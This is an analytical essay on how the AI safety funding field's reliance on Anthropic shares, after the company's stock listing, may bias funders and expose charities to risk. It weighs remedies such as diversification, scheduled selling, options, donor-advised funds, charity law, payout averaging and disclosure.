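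In the same exchange, one person suggested that a warning about AI might be more convincing from someone whose shares would lose value if people believed it. Others doubted that this would persuade the public, who often assume that talk of extinction is good for business. Coxon evidently expected this reaction, since he insisted in his resignation post that the fear "is not a marketing stunt". Inside the company, holding shares may help, because an employee can more persuasively ask colleagues to accept a loss that she will bear too.

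### What ownership does to beliefs

People who buy shares in a company usually liked it already, and people who join Anthropic tend to agree with its approach. Their optimism is therefore poor evidence that owning shares makes people optimistic. Experiments can isolate the effect of ownership by giving people something to own and measuring how their beliefs change.

In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (2021), the economists Samuel Hartzmark, Samuel Hirshman and Alex Imas studied how owning a good affects people's expectations about it. Participants owned some goods and not others, saw news about how each was doing, and said what they expected next. They reacted more strongly to news about the goods they owned, becoming too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. Their beliefs about the other goods were close to what the evidence justified. The researchers attributed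 the difference to attention, because people thought more about what they owned and read too much into the latest news.

The experiments support the claim that ownership distorts beliefs, though not in the way critics of AI safety funders usually have in mind. A donor who behaved like these participants would overreact to both good and bad news. She might think too highly of Anthropic in early December, when its shares were at a record, and too badly of it in the week in November when they fell by a third. Her budget might then follow the share price more closely than it should.

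The result is harder to apply to judgements about danger. The participants were forecasting how a good would do, for modest stakes and over a short time. A funder judges whether a company's safety work is sound, argues about it with colleagues and may hold the shares for years. Those arguments might correct her mistakes, but colleagues who own the same shares might make the same mistakes.

### Grantees who depend on the company's donors

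A charity can feel pressure from its donors' AI shareholdings even if it owns no shares itself. Suppose a research group gets a third of its income from Anthropic staff and has to choose between studying how well Anthropic keeps its safety promises and studying a technical problem that every AI company has. Even if no donor makes a threat, the director may wonder how the donors would react and choose the technical study for that reason. The choice would be easy to justify because the technical study is also worth doing.

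Donors' preferences could have a similar effect even if no charity censored itself. If Anthropic's staff mostly fund research that fits the company's plans, groups doing that research grow, while groups that want the company to stop, such as PauseAI, don't. In a few years, the field could contain many more researchers friendly to the company without anyone changing their mind.

These two effects would look much the same from outside, since in both cases critical work is missing, but they call for different responses. A promise never to interfere with a charity's findings might help a nervous director, but it does not help a group that never got a grant.

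Medicine has long had the same problem. When a drug company funds the institute that tests its drugs, the institute finds it harder to announce that a drug doesn't work. This is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic's staff, who give as private individuals. Thousands of them choose separately, and some disagree with their employer. A charity with 200 donors at Anthropic can offend ten of them more safely than an institute can offend its only sponsor. That protection would be weaker if the donors followed the same few advisers.

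A record of Anthropic-funded groups publishing work that hurt Anthropic would be the best answer to the worry, but it can't exist yet because most of the money isn't available until spring 2027.

### Friends and former colleagues

The employee in the Carlsmith exchange thought social surroundings distort people's judgement far more than shares do, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times the effect. They also listed pressures they faced themselves, including a secure and prestigious job, fear of saying something wrong or hurting someone, and the pleasure of knowing things that outsiders don't.

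AI safety funders and Anthropic have been close from the start. Carlsmith left a funder to join Anthropic, and that funder's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. KSL reports that Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei got to know each other as doctoral students partly through a conversation on a shared car journey about which charitable causes could do the most good. Philanthropists interested in the same question have been part of their circle ever since.

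Ties like these could affect grants. A funder may find it easier to trust a safety plan written by someone she has known for ten years, and awkward to fund a campaign that calls that person reckless. Working at the company also affects people's views. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helps to justify pushing ahead. Employees who hear such fears every day can come to believe that slowing down is dangerous, even if they own no shares.

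A funder who has social ties to people at Anthropic can also learn from them which safety teams have real influence, and she may hear about problems before the public does. Cutting those ties would make her more independent but less well informed. The information is probably worth more than the independence when she is making decisions about technical research, but I expect someone without those ties to judge better whether the company should be allowed to continue.

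In most cases the personal ties came before the money, and the friendships would remain even if Anthropic's shares became worthless. This makes it very hard to say how much of any leniency towards the company comes from its share price.

### Votes that may follow pledged shares

Pledges may also give staff a say in how Anthropic is run. According to thezvi, employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, and their votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. thezvi also writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board.

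NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms part of this from Anthropic's registration statement. Class E is for employees other than the co-founders, carries votes on limited matters and gives no right to profits. The article doesn't mention pledged shares, so the link between pledges and votes rests on one reader's interpretation of the filing.

If that interpretation is right, early staff would have most of the votes: roughly 64%, based on the estimate that they pledged about 154 million of the staff's 242 million pledged shares. They joined when Anthropic was small and safety was its main attraction, which is a reason to welcome the arrangement. But they also have the largest charitable stakes. An employee voting on whether to overrule the trust would know that delaying a profitable model could cost her favourite charities millions.

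### Slowdowns, regulation and critics

Holly Elmore accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund PauseAI US for Anthropic's sake, which is the most direct claim that these channels have changed a decision. A refusal alone doesn't prove this, because an unbiased funder could also think that a public campaign is a poor use of money or that its methods would put politicians off. Elmore also has a stake in the dispute, since the grant would have gone to her own group.

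Much of the money would not go to campaigns for regulation even if every donor were impartial, because the match and the tax rules favour registered charities. When an early Anthropic employee gives one share to a registered charity, the charity receives four shares with the three-for-one match. To support a campaign group that isn't a registered charity, she has to sell the share, pay tax on the gain and give what is left, perhaps two thirds of a share. The charity therefore gets six times as much as the campaign group would, or three times as much if the donor is a newer employee with the one-for-one match. The employee in the Carlsmith exchange now suspects that pledging so much to charities was a mistake, because political giving may be worth more than the tax advantages and the match.

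The rules let charities criticise AI companies but limit how much they can lobby, so a shortage of money for campaigns isn't proof of bias.

But holders of AI shares have also funded some of the industry's sharpest critics. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Tallinn signed the letter, although he had owned a stake in Anthropic for about two years. He was worried about AI long before he invested in it, though, and a typical engineer who became rich at Anthropic may be more easily influenced by owning shares.

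Anthropic's gift to the advocacy group Public First Action deserves some weight, but a company can support rules it already expects to follow. According to thezvi, Anthropic won't slow its frontier work alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A shareholder with the same view might sincerely back a law that binds every company and oppose a measure that binds only Anthropic. This would be good policy if slowing down alone just hands the lead to a less careful company. It also best protects the share price, so a shareholder's support is weak evidence that the policy is right.

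Haste doesn't always raise the share price, either. Anthropic's largest daily gain came on the day Amodei announced a training delay, though the delay may not have caused it. If investors come to value caution, a donor's interests in the share price and in safety will conflict less often.

The clearest test for bias would compare organisations' growth over several years. It would support the critics if organisations that recommend binding limits on AI companies consistently grew more slowly than the field as the field came to depend more on AI shares. Slow growth alone wouldn't be enough, because weak organisations also grow slowly, so the evidence would be stronger if funders with no AI shares rated the same organisations highly. Evidence against bias would be easier to interpret. For example, the worry would look much smaller if Anthropic's staff funded work that led to a costly restriction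 on Anthropic.

My guess is that holding AI shares makes funders somewhat slower to back measures aimed at Anthropic in particular, and has little effect on their support for technical research or industry-wide rules. The evidence for this is mostly indirect.

### Evaluators that refuse company money

Independence matters most for *evaluators*, the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and check companies' safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. A rule like this prevents the most obvious abuse, in which a company pays for a favourable report. It doesn't necessarily reach money that comes from the company's shares:

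| Money offered to an evaluator | Who gives it | Does a ban on company payments stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fee for testing a model | The company | Yes |
| Matching shares | The company, usually through a donor-advised fund | Only if the rule covers the match |
| An employee's own shares | The employee's donor-advised fund | No |
| A grant from a funder with AI shares | The funder | No |

An evaluator that extended its rule to every funder in the table would have to turn down most of the field's money. The OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic, Tallinn's fund and Coefficient (whose main donors invested in Anthropic) account for about three quarters of the giving expected in 2026, and some of the rest comes from donors whose holdings are not public.

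Under a less drastic rule, an evaluator would refuse gifts from current staff of the companies it tests and limit how much of its budget can depend on any one company's shares. It could still accept money from Coefficient, most of which comes from a Facebook fortune. But it would have to know where each gift came from. Donor-advised funds let donors give anonymously, so the evaluator would have to refuse anonymous gifts or ask the donor privately.

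Government funding, which pays for the UK AI Security Institute, is not tied to AI share prices. But governments have their own interests, such as attracting investment from AI companies, so an evaluator with both public and private funders is probably safer than one with only one kind.

No funding rule covers social ties. Anthropic has agreed to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who do their checking from inside the company. Even if they refused all money connected with its shares, they could still become attached to the staff they see every day. Replacing them every year or so would limit this, but each new evaluator would need months to learn how the company works.

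## Selling, diversifying and smoothing: ways to reduce the exposure

Most safety groups need funding too much to refuse money that comes from AI shares. Shareholders can do more to reduce the exposure by selling their shares, insuring them or paying out the money more evenly, and each method addresses a different risk. They face single-company risk; *industry-wide risk*, which comes from the fortunes of AI as a whole; and *timing risk*, the chance that a donor needs money when the price is low. Owning the shares may also bias their judgement.

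| Tool | Single-company risk | Industry-wide risk | Timing risk | Biased judgement | Hedge against AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap into a basket of AI shares | Mostly gone | Stays | Mostly stays | Less favour to one company | Kept |
| Swap into a broad share index | Mostly gone | Mostly gone | Smaller | Mostly gone | Mostly lost |
| Sell on a fixed schedule and hold cash | Falls with each sale | Falls with each sale | Smaller | Falls with each sale | Falls with each sale |
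| Buy put options | Limited | Limited | Smaller | Mostly stays | Kept, at a price |
| Give shares to an account that keeps them | Stays | Stays | Stays | Only the personal stake goes | Kept |
| Average payouts over several years | Stays | Stays | Smaller for grantees | Stays | Kept |
| Hold reserves at the charity | Stays | Stays | Smaller for the charity | Stays | Not affected |

A donor who swaps Anthropic shares for a basket of AI company shares gives up very little. On Dickens's figures, about 60% of the variance (the square of volatility) of a large company's shares is specific to that company, and the swap removes most of that company-specific part. It also strengthens the hedge and gives the donor less reason to favour Anthropic over its rivals, though she would still lose money if governments slowed the whole industry.

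Moving the money into a broad index fund also removes most of the industry-wide risk, along with most of the hedge the shares provided. Some exposure remains because, by one forum commenter's count, seven large technology companies made up around 30% of the S&P 500 in 2024.

### What donors can do

Anthropic's staff face limits on when they can sell their shares, even after the lock-up ends. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, most of them need a *10b5-1 plan*, named after a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. The plan is a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, to protect the seller from accusations of insider trading. Staff can set one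 up only in a five-day window around each quarterly report, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the SEC's minimum.

A share price with a volatility of 60% a year typically moves by about 24% over a 60-day wait. The wait will frustrate someone who wants to react to the news, but it suits a donor who wants to sell steadily, because she can't respond to a headline by holding on to her shares. Companies usually impose these selling plans only on senior executives.

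A donor who sold a quarter of her Anthropic shares at the close on each of 19, 24 and 27 November and 4 December, in the company's first weeks of trading, would have received $99.24 a share on average. Selling them all on one of those days would have brought between $81.91 and $126 a share. Selling on a schedule doesn't raise the price she can expect, but it rules out both the best and worst results. If she had instead sold enough to raise the same amount of money on each date, she would have averaged only $96.80, because she would have sold more shares when the price was low. It is therefore slightly better to sell a fixed number of shares each time, unless a charity is relying on an exact sum.

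She will be selling alongside many other people. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the planned releases, based on a version of the prospectus written before the offering grew. Up to 1.6 billion shares could become available in the first 76 days, up to 1.7 billion more just after the 2026 annual results, and up to 3 billion after the next quarter's results or on day 180, whichever comes first. The last release is about eight times the number of shares traded on 30 November. Most holders won't sell at once, and index funds have to buy some of the shares. The Straits Times carried an estimate that these funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, roughly 300 million, about as many as the release due on 15 December.

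The founders have to sell more slowly. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they can sell up to 29% of their holdings after the first-quarter results. Dario Amodei still had 202.8 million shares and share units directly and 35.9 million through trusts after his sale in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. So he could sell about 69 million next spring, worth $5.7 billion at the offer price.

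### Give first, then sell

Someone who plans to give the money to charity can usually give more by donating the shares before they are sold. An Anthropic engineer might have 1,000 shares that were worth $10 each when she received them. If she sells them at $83, state and federal tax could take up to about 37% of the gain, leaving her as little as about $56,000 to give. If she instead puts the shares into a donor-advised fund and Anthropic matches them one for one, the fund would hold 2,000 shares worth $166,000 and could sell them tax-free.

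UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* reports that some members of Congress object to the tax revenue lost when the two companies' founders give shares this way. If Congress changed the law, shares already in a charitable account would probably be unaffected, which is a reason to give early even if the grants come later.

Giving early is harder while the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales. Staff who sold a tenth of their shares at the listing can give cash now, but cash brings no match. If those shares could have been matched in the spring, giving the cash now is worthwhile only when a charity is in serious trouble. But someone who plans to give more than Anthropic will match can sell the shares that would go unmatched and fund urgent work without losing any match.

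### What insurance costs

A donor can also keep her shares and limit the loss by buying *put options*, which give her the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. The standard pricing formula, Black–Scholes, can be used to estimate the cost. For a $100 share with a volatility of 60% and an interest rate of 4%, the right to sell at $70 for one year costs about $7.30, and the right to sell at $100 costs about $21. At a volatility of 80%, which may be more realistic for a newly listed AI company, the $70 put costs about $12.50.

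So protection against losing more than 30% costs at least 7% of the holding each year, as much as Dickens expected AI shares to return. A shareholder can pay for it by selling a *call option*, which gives someone else the right to buy her share at a fixed price. In the first example, selling a call at about $180 covers the cost of the $70 put. She then can't lose more than 30% or gain more than about 80% in the year. This suits a mission hedger poorly, because she holds the shares to gain from booms and has given up any gain above that limit.

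Lock-up agreements usually forbid hedging as well as selling, and many companies never let their staff trade options on the employer's shares. Item 407(i) of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires listed companies to tell shareholders their policy on hedging by staff, so Anthropic should have to publish its rule before its first election of directors as a listed company. Section 1259 of the US tax code treats a hedge that removes nearly all the risk as a sale, so a donor who used one would owe the tax she was trying to put off. A donor-advised fund or foundation isn't an employee and pays little or no tax, so it could buy puts more easily once the lock-up on its shares ended.

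### What the law asks of charities that receive shares

Many large *sponsors*, the charities that run donor-advised funds, sell listed shares soon after receiving them and invest the money in investment funds the donor picks from a set list. Others allow the shares to stay in the donor's account. A donor with a preference should ask before she gives, because she can't take the shares back.

Recipients cannot sell some donated shares right away. Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's model wording for prospectuses, explains that holders can sell unregistered shares to the public only under an exemption, such as the SEC's Rule 144, which usually requires them to hold the shares for at least six months. Recipients of the non-voting shares that Anthropic gave in October 2026 to match staff gifts may therefore be unable to sell them publicly until about April 2027, even if no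 lock-up applies.

Once a charity can sell its shares, the law generally requires it to diversify. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act. Section 3(e)(4) requires charities to diversify unless they reasonably decide that "because of special circumstances, the purposes of the fund are better served without diversification". Section 3(e)(5) requires them to decide, within a reasonable time of receiving property, whether to keep it.

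A mission hedge could count as a special circumstance. The US tax authority's Notice 2015-62 also lets managers of private foundations consider their charitable purpose when they invest, even if they expect a lower return. But a charity could defend a basket of AI shares on these grounds much more easily than shares in Anthropic alone, because the extra risk of holding a single company does not help the mission. The OpenAI Foundation probably has a stronger case for keeping one company's shares, since its stake helps it control OpenAI.

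Section 4943 of the federal tax code also limits concentrated holdings. A private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors, generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them. Donor-advised funds face the same limit. A foundation that exceeds the limit because of a gift usually has five years to sell the excess, though it may keep up to 2% of the company whatever its insiders own.

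Ordinary staff are far below the limit, but the founders might reach it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If the founders all gave to one foundation, and the tax authority counted those votes in full, the foundation could keep only about 340 million of the 1.36 billion shares they have pledged. Giving to seven separate foundations would probably avoid the problem. Section 4944 penalises foundations for reckless investments, but its regulations exempt shares received as a gift.

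These rules apply to charities, so they probably don't cover Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which is a company. Nobody outside Anthropic could easily force the fund to diversify.

### Averaging payouts over three years

Many foundations smooth their giving by paying out a percentage of their average value over several years. The table follows a fund that was worth 100 for several years, then rises to 300 and falls to 90:

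| Year | Value of the fund | 10% of current value | 10% of the three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 300 | 30 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 90 | 9 | 16.3 |
| Total | | 49 | 43 |

A charity that relies on this fund loses 70% of its income in year 3 under the first rule and only 2% under the second. But the second rule's year 3 payout is 18% of the fund's remaining value, which the fund can't sustain for long. If the share price then stayed flat, the payout would be about 15.5 in year 4 and 7.4 in year 5. Averaging postpones the cut by two years, which gives the charity time to find other donors or shrink without layoffs.

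Averaging also costs money. The fund held back 13.3 in year 2 and kept it in shares, which were worth only 4 after the price fell. The charity's income became steadier, but the fund was just as exposed as before.

Whether this drawback of smoothing matters depends on how urgent the work is. If the good a charity does grows with the logarithm of its income, and every year counts equally, smoothed and unsmoothed payouts do almost exactly the same good over years 2 and 3. If safety money counts twice as much in year 2, perhaps because powerful AI is close, the smoothed payouts in both years would have to be 21% larger to do as much good as the unsmoothed ones.

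A fund can get the steadier income more cheaply by selling the shares behind whatever it holds back. It would still pay 16.7 in year 2, but would enter year 3 with 13.3 in cash and could pay out about 22 instead of 16.3. For the same reason, the August 2026 forum post by an adviser to large donors usefully recommends that donors work out how much they can securely commit over two years, because a donor who writes one cheque and can't follow it up often does more harm than one who never wrote it. A donor can be sure of that sum only if she has already sold the shares that will pay for it.

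Some states presume that a charity is acting imprudently if it spends more than 7% of an endowment's three-year average value in a year. This applies only to money that a donor asked the charity to preserve. A donor who thinks the next few years matter most should state that her gift may be spent in full.

### What charities can do for themselves

Charities that depend on grants can't choose what their donors hold, but they can move the risk back to the funder by asking for fixed dollar amounts over several years instead of a number of shares. Getting the whole grant in advance is safer still, because the charity already has the money if the funder later runs out. A charity that receives shares should normally sell them as soon as it can, because it pays its staff in dollars.

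A limit on how much of a charity's budget comes from any one source helps only if donors whose wealth is in the same company's shares count as one source. If a charity gets 8% of its income from each of five Anthropic engineers, 40% of its income depends on one share price, even though each engineer gives a modest share. A director who doesn't know what a donor's wealth consists of can ask.

The group with 60% of its income from donors who hold AI shares needed about 11 months of reserves to get through a 70% cut in their gifts without layoffs. If it limited such income to a quarter of its budget, the same cut would reduce its income by 17.5%. It could shrink to match by not replacing people who left, which would use up reserves worth about five weeks of spending. Around four months of reserves would then be enough, including the three months it keeps for the costs of closing.

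A strict limit on income from AI company shares means turning down money in a boom, when the most is available. A group could instead apply the limit to its permanent spending, and use anything above it for computing, short contracts or reserves. This seems better than refusing the gift. However, some funders won't support a charity that has a large reserve, and a group that saves during a boom will lose some good candidates to groups that hire.

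### Should a donor hold or sell?

Benjamin Todd made the case for holding, though he felt uneasy about it, in a reply under his 2024 post about an AI crash. He imagined AI companies growing from 5% of the stock market to more than 50%. Their shares would beat the index about tenfold, so a donor in an index fund would miss over 90% of the gain, and one who had avoided AI would miss about 95%. He thought that unless disaster was very likely, much of the money's value could come from what donors did with it after the transition.

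His numbers overstate what a donor would give up today, because AI companies are now a much larger part of the market. If they already make up a fifth of an index and grow to half, their shares beat it by a factor of 2.5, not ten. A donor who sells three quarters of her AI shares also keeps a quarter of any later gain.

The forum adviser argues the opposite. Many donors hold their wealth in one company's shares but give only to charities with the most solid evidence. He thinks they should instead diversify their wealth and take more risk in their giving. He cites the finance researcher Hendrik Bessembinder, who studied about 26,000 US shares since 1926. Most returned less over their lifetime than short-term government bonds, and 4% of companies produced the market's entire net gain. Chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026. Yet Anthropic's staff kept so many of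 their shares in the spring tender offer that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. The adviser discloses that he runs a fund that newly diversified donors might give to.

Bessembinder's figures probably overstate the danger for Anthropic, since they include thousands of small companies that were always likely to fail. But they also show that the typical share does worse than the average, which is a good reason to prefer a basket of shares. Aspiriant, a wealth adviser, sells this kind of advice, but its leaflet *Planning for What's Next at Anthropic* correctly adds that an employee's salary and future share awards already depend on the same company.

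The adviser also argues that a donation will do the most good just after a crash, when only diversified donors will still have money to give. On current figures, this effect would be modest. If funders with clear links to AI companies cut their giving by 70%, a dollar would do about 1.2 times as much good, or about 1.4 times once Anthropic's staff are giving too. Both multiples would be lower if the crash meant that AI had become less dangerous.

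Another commenter under Todd's post called on safety donors to divest, and compared them to climate donors who invest in oil. He worried less that holding the shares would help the companies than that people who expected to give away a billion dollars would find reasons to oppose a pause, even if the shares sat in a donor-advised fund. He also expected AI shares to soar only months before a disaster, too late to spend the money. A critic asked how much harm the conflict of interest would do compared with the extra donations, and nobody in the exchange could put a number on it. But both of the commenter's points are stronger for people who expect powerful AI soon, who often hold the most AI shares.

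Tax is the weakest argument for holding shares already promised to charity, because a donor-advised fund can sell shares without paying tax. Keeping an Anthropic share in such a fund is therefore the same decision as buying it today with cash. Most advisers would not tell a charity with $10 million in cash to put it all into one newly listed company.

The earlier estimates of the hedge suggest that a donor who cares mainly about AI safety should keep roughly a fifth to a third of her charitable money in AI shares, preferably spread across several companies. The field already holds a lot of Anthropic stock, which is a reason to choose the lower end or less. Whatever she believes about AI, she should keep the money for the next two or three years of grants in cash or short-term bonds.

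### What funders have disclosed

Outsiders can follow the sales of Anthropic's leaders closely but can see very little of anyone else's:

| Holder | Public | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | Sales of $1.96 billion at the listing | How much they will sell next, and how much of the cash will go to charity |
| Other Anthropic staff | Sales by senior officers | Everyone else's sales |
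| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | The number of shares it holds | Whether and when it will sell |
| Good Ventures and its founders | They sold Meta shares to diversify, and moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 | Which nonprofit, and whether it still holds the shares |
| OpenAI Foundation | The approximate size of its stake and its $1 billion giving plan | A schedule for selling |
| Jaan Tallinn and Macroscopic | That they invested early in Anthropic | How much they still hold, and any policy on selling |

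Most of the detail in the first two rows comes from Form 4, which directors and senior officers have to file with the SEC within two business days of a trade. Anthropic's finance chief reported in *Form 4* (Rao, 2026) that he sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at about $90 to $92 each, raising about $75 million from roughly 5% of the shares and options he listed. Since 2023, the form has also had to include gifts of shares, so anyone will be able to see when a founder starts to fulfil the 80% pledge, though the form doesn't have to name the charity that receives the shares.

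Nothing comparable covers most safety funders. Good Ventures' founders sold Meta shares over more than a decade, which is the clearest public example of a large safety donor reducing its dependence on one company. A charity that wants to know how exposed its funders are to Anthropic shares has to ask them.

A funder could disclose its exposure without revealing its exact holdings by publishing the fraction of its assets in AI shares to the nearest tenth, whether it sells on a schedule, and how many years of planned grants it holds in cash. The cash figure matters most to a grantee. Private foundations must also list their investments in public annual tax returns, though these often appear more than a year late. If the nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake is a private foundation, its return should eventually show whether it kept the shares. Donor-advised funds don't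 have to report what any single account holds.
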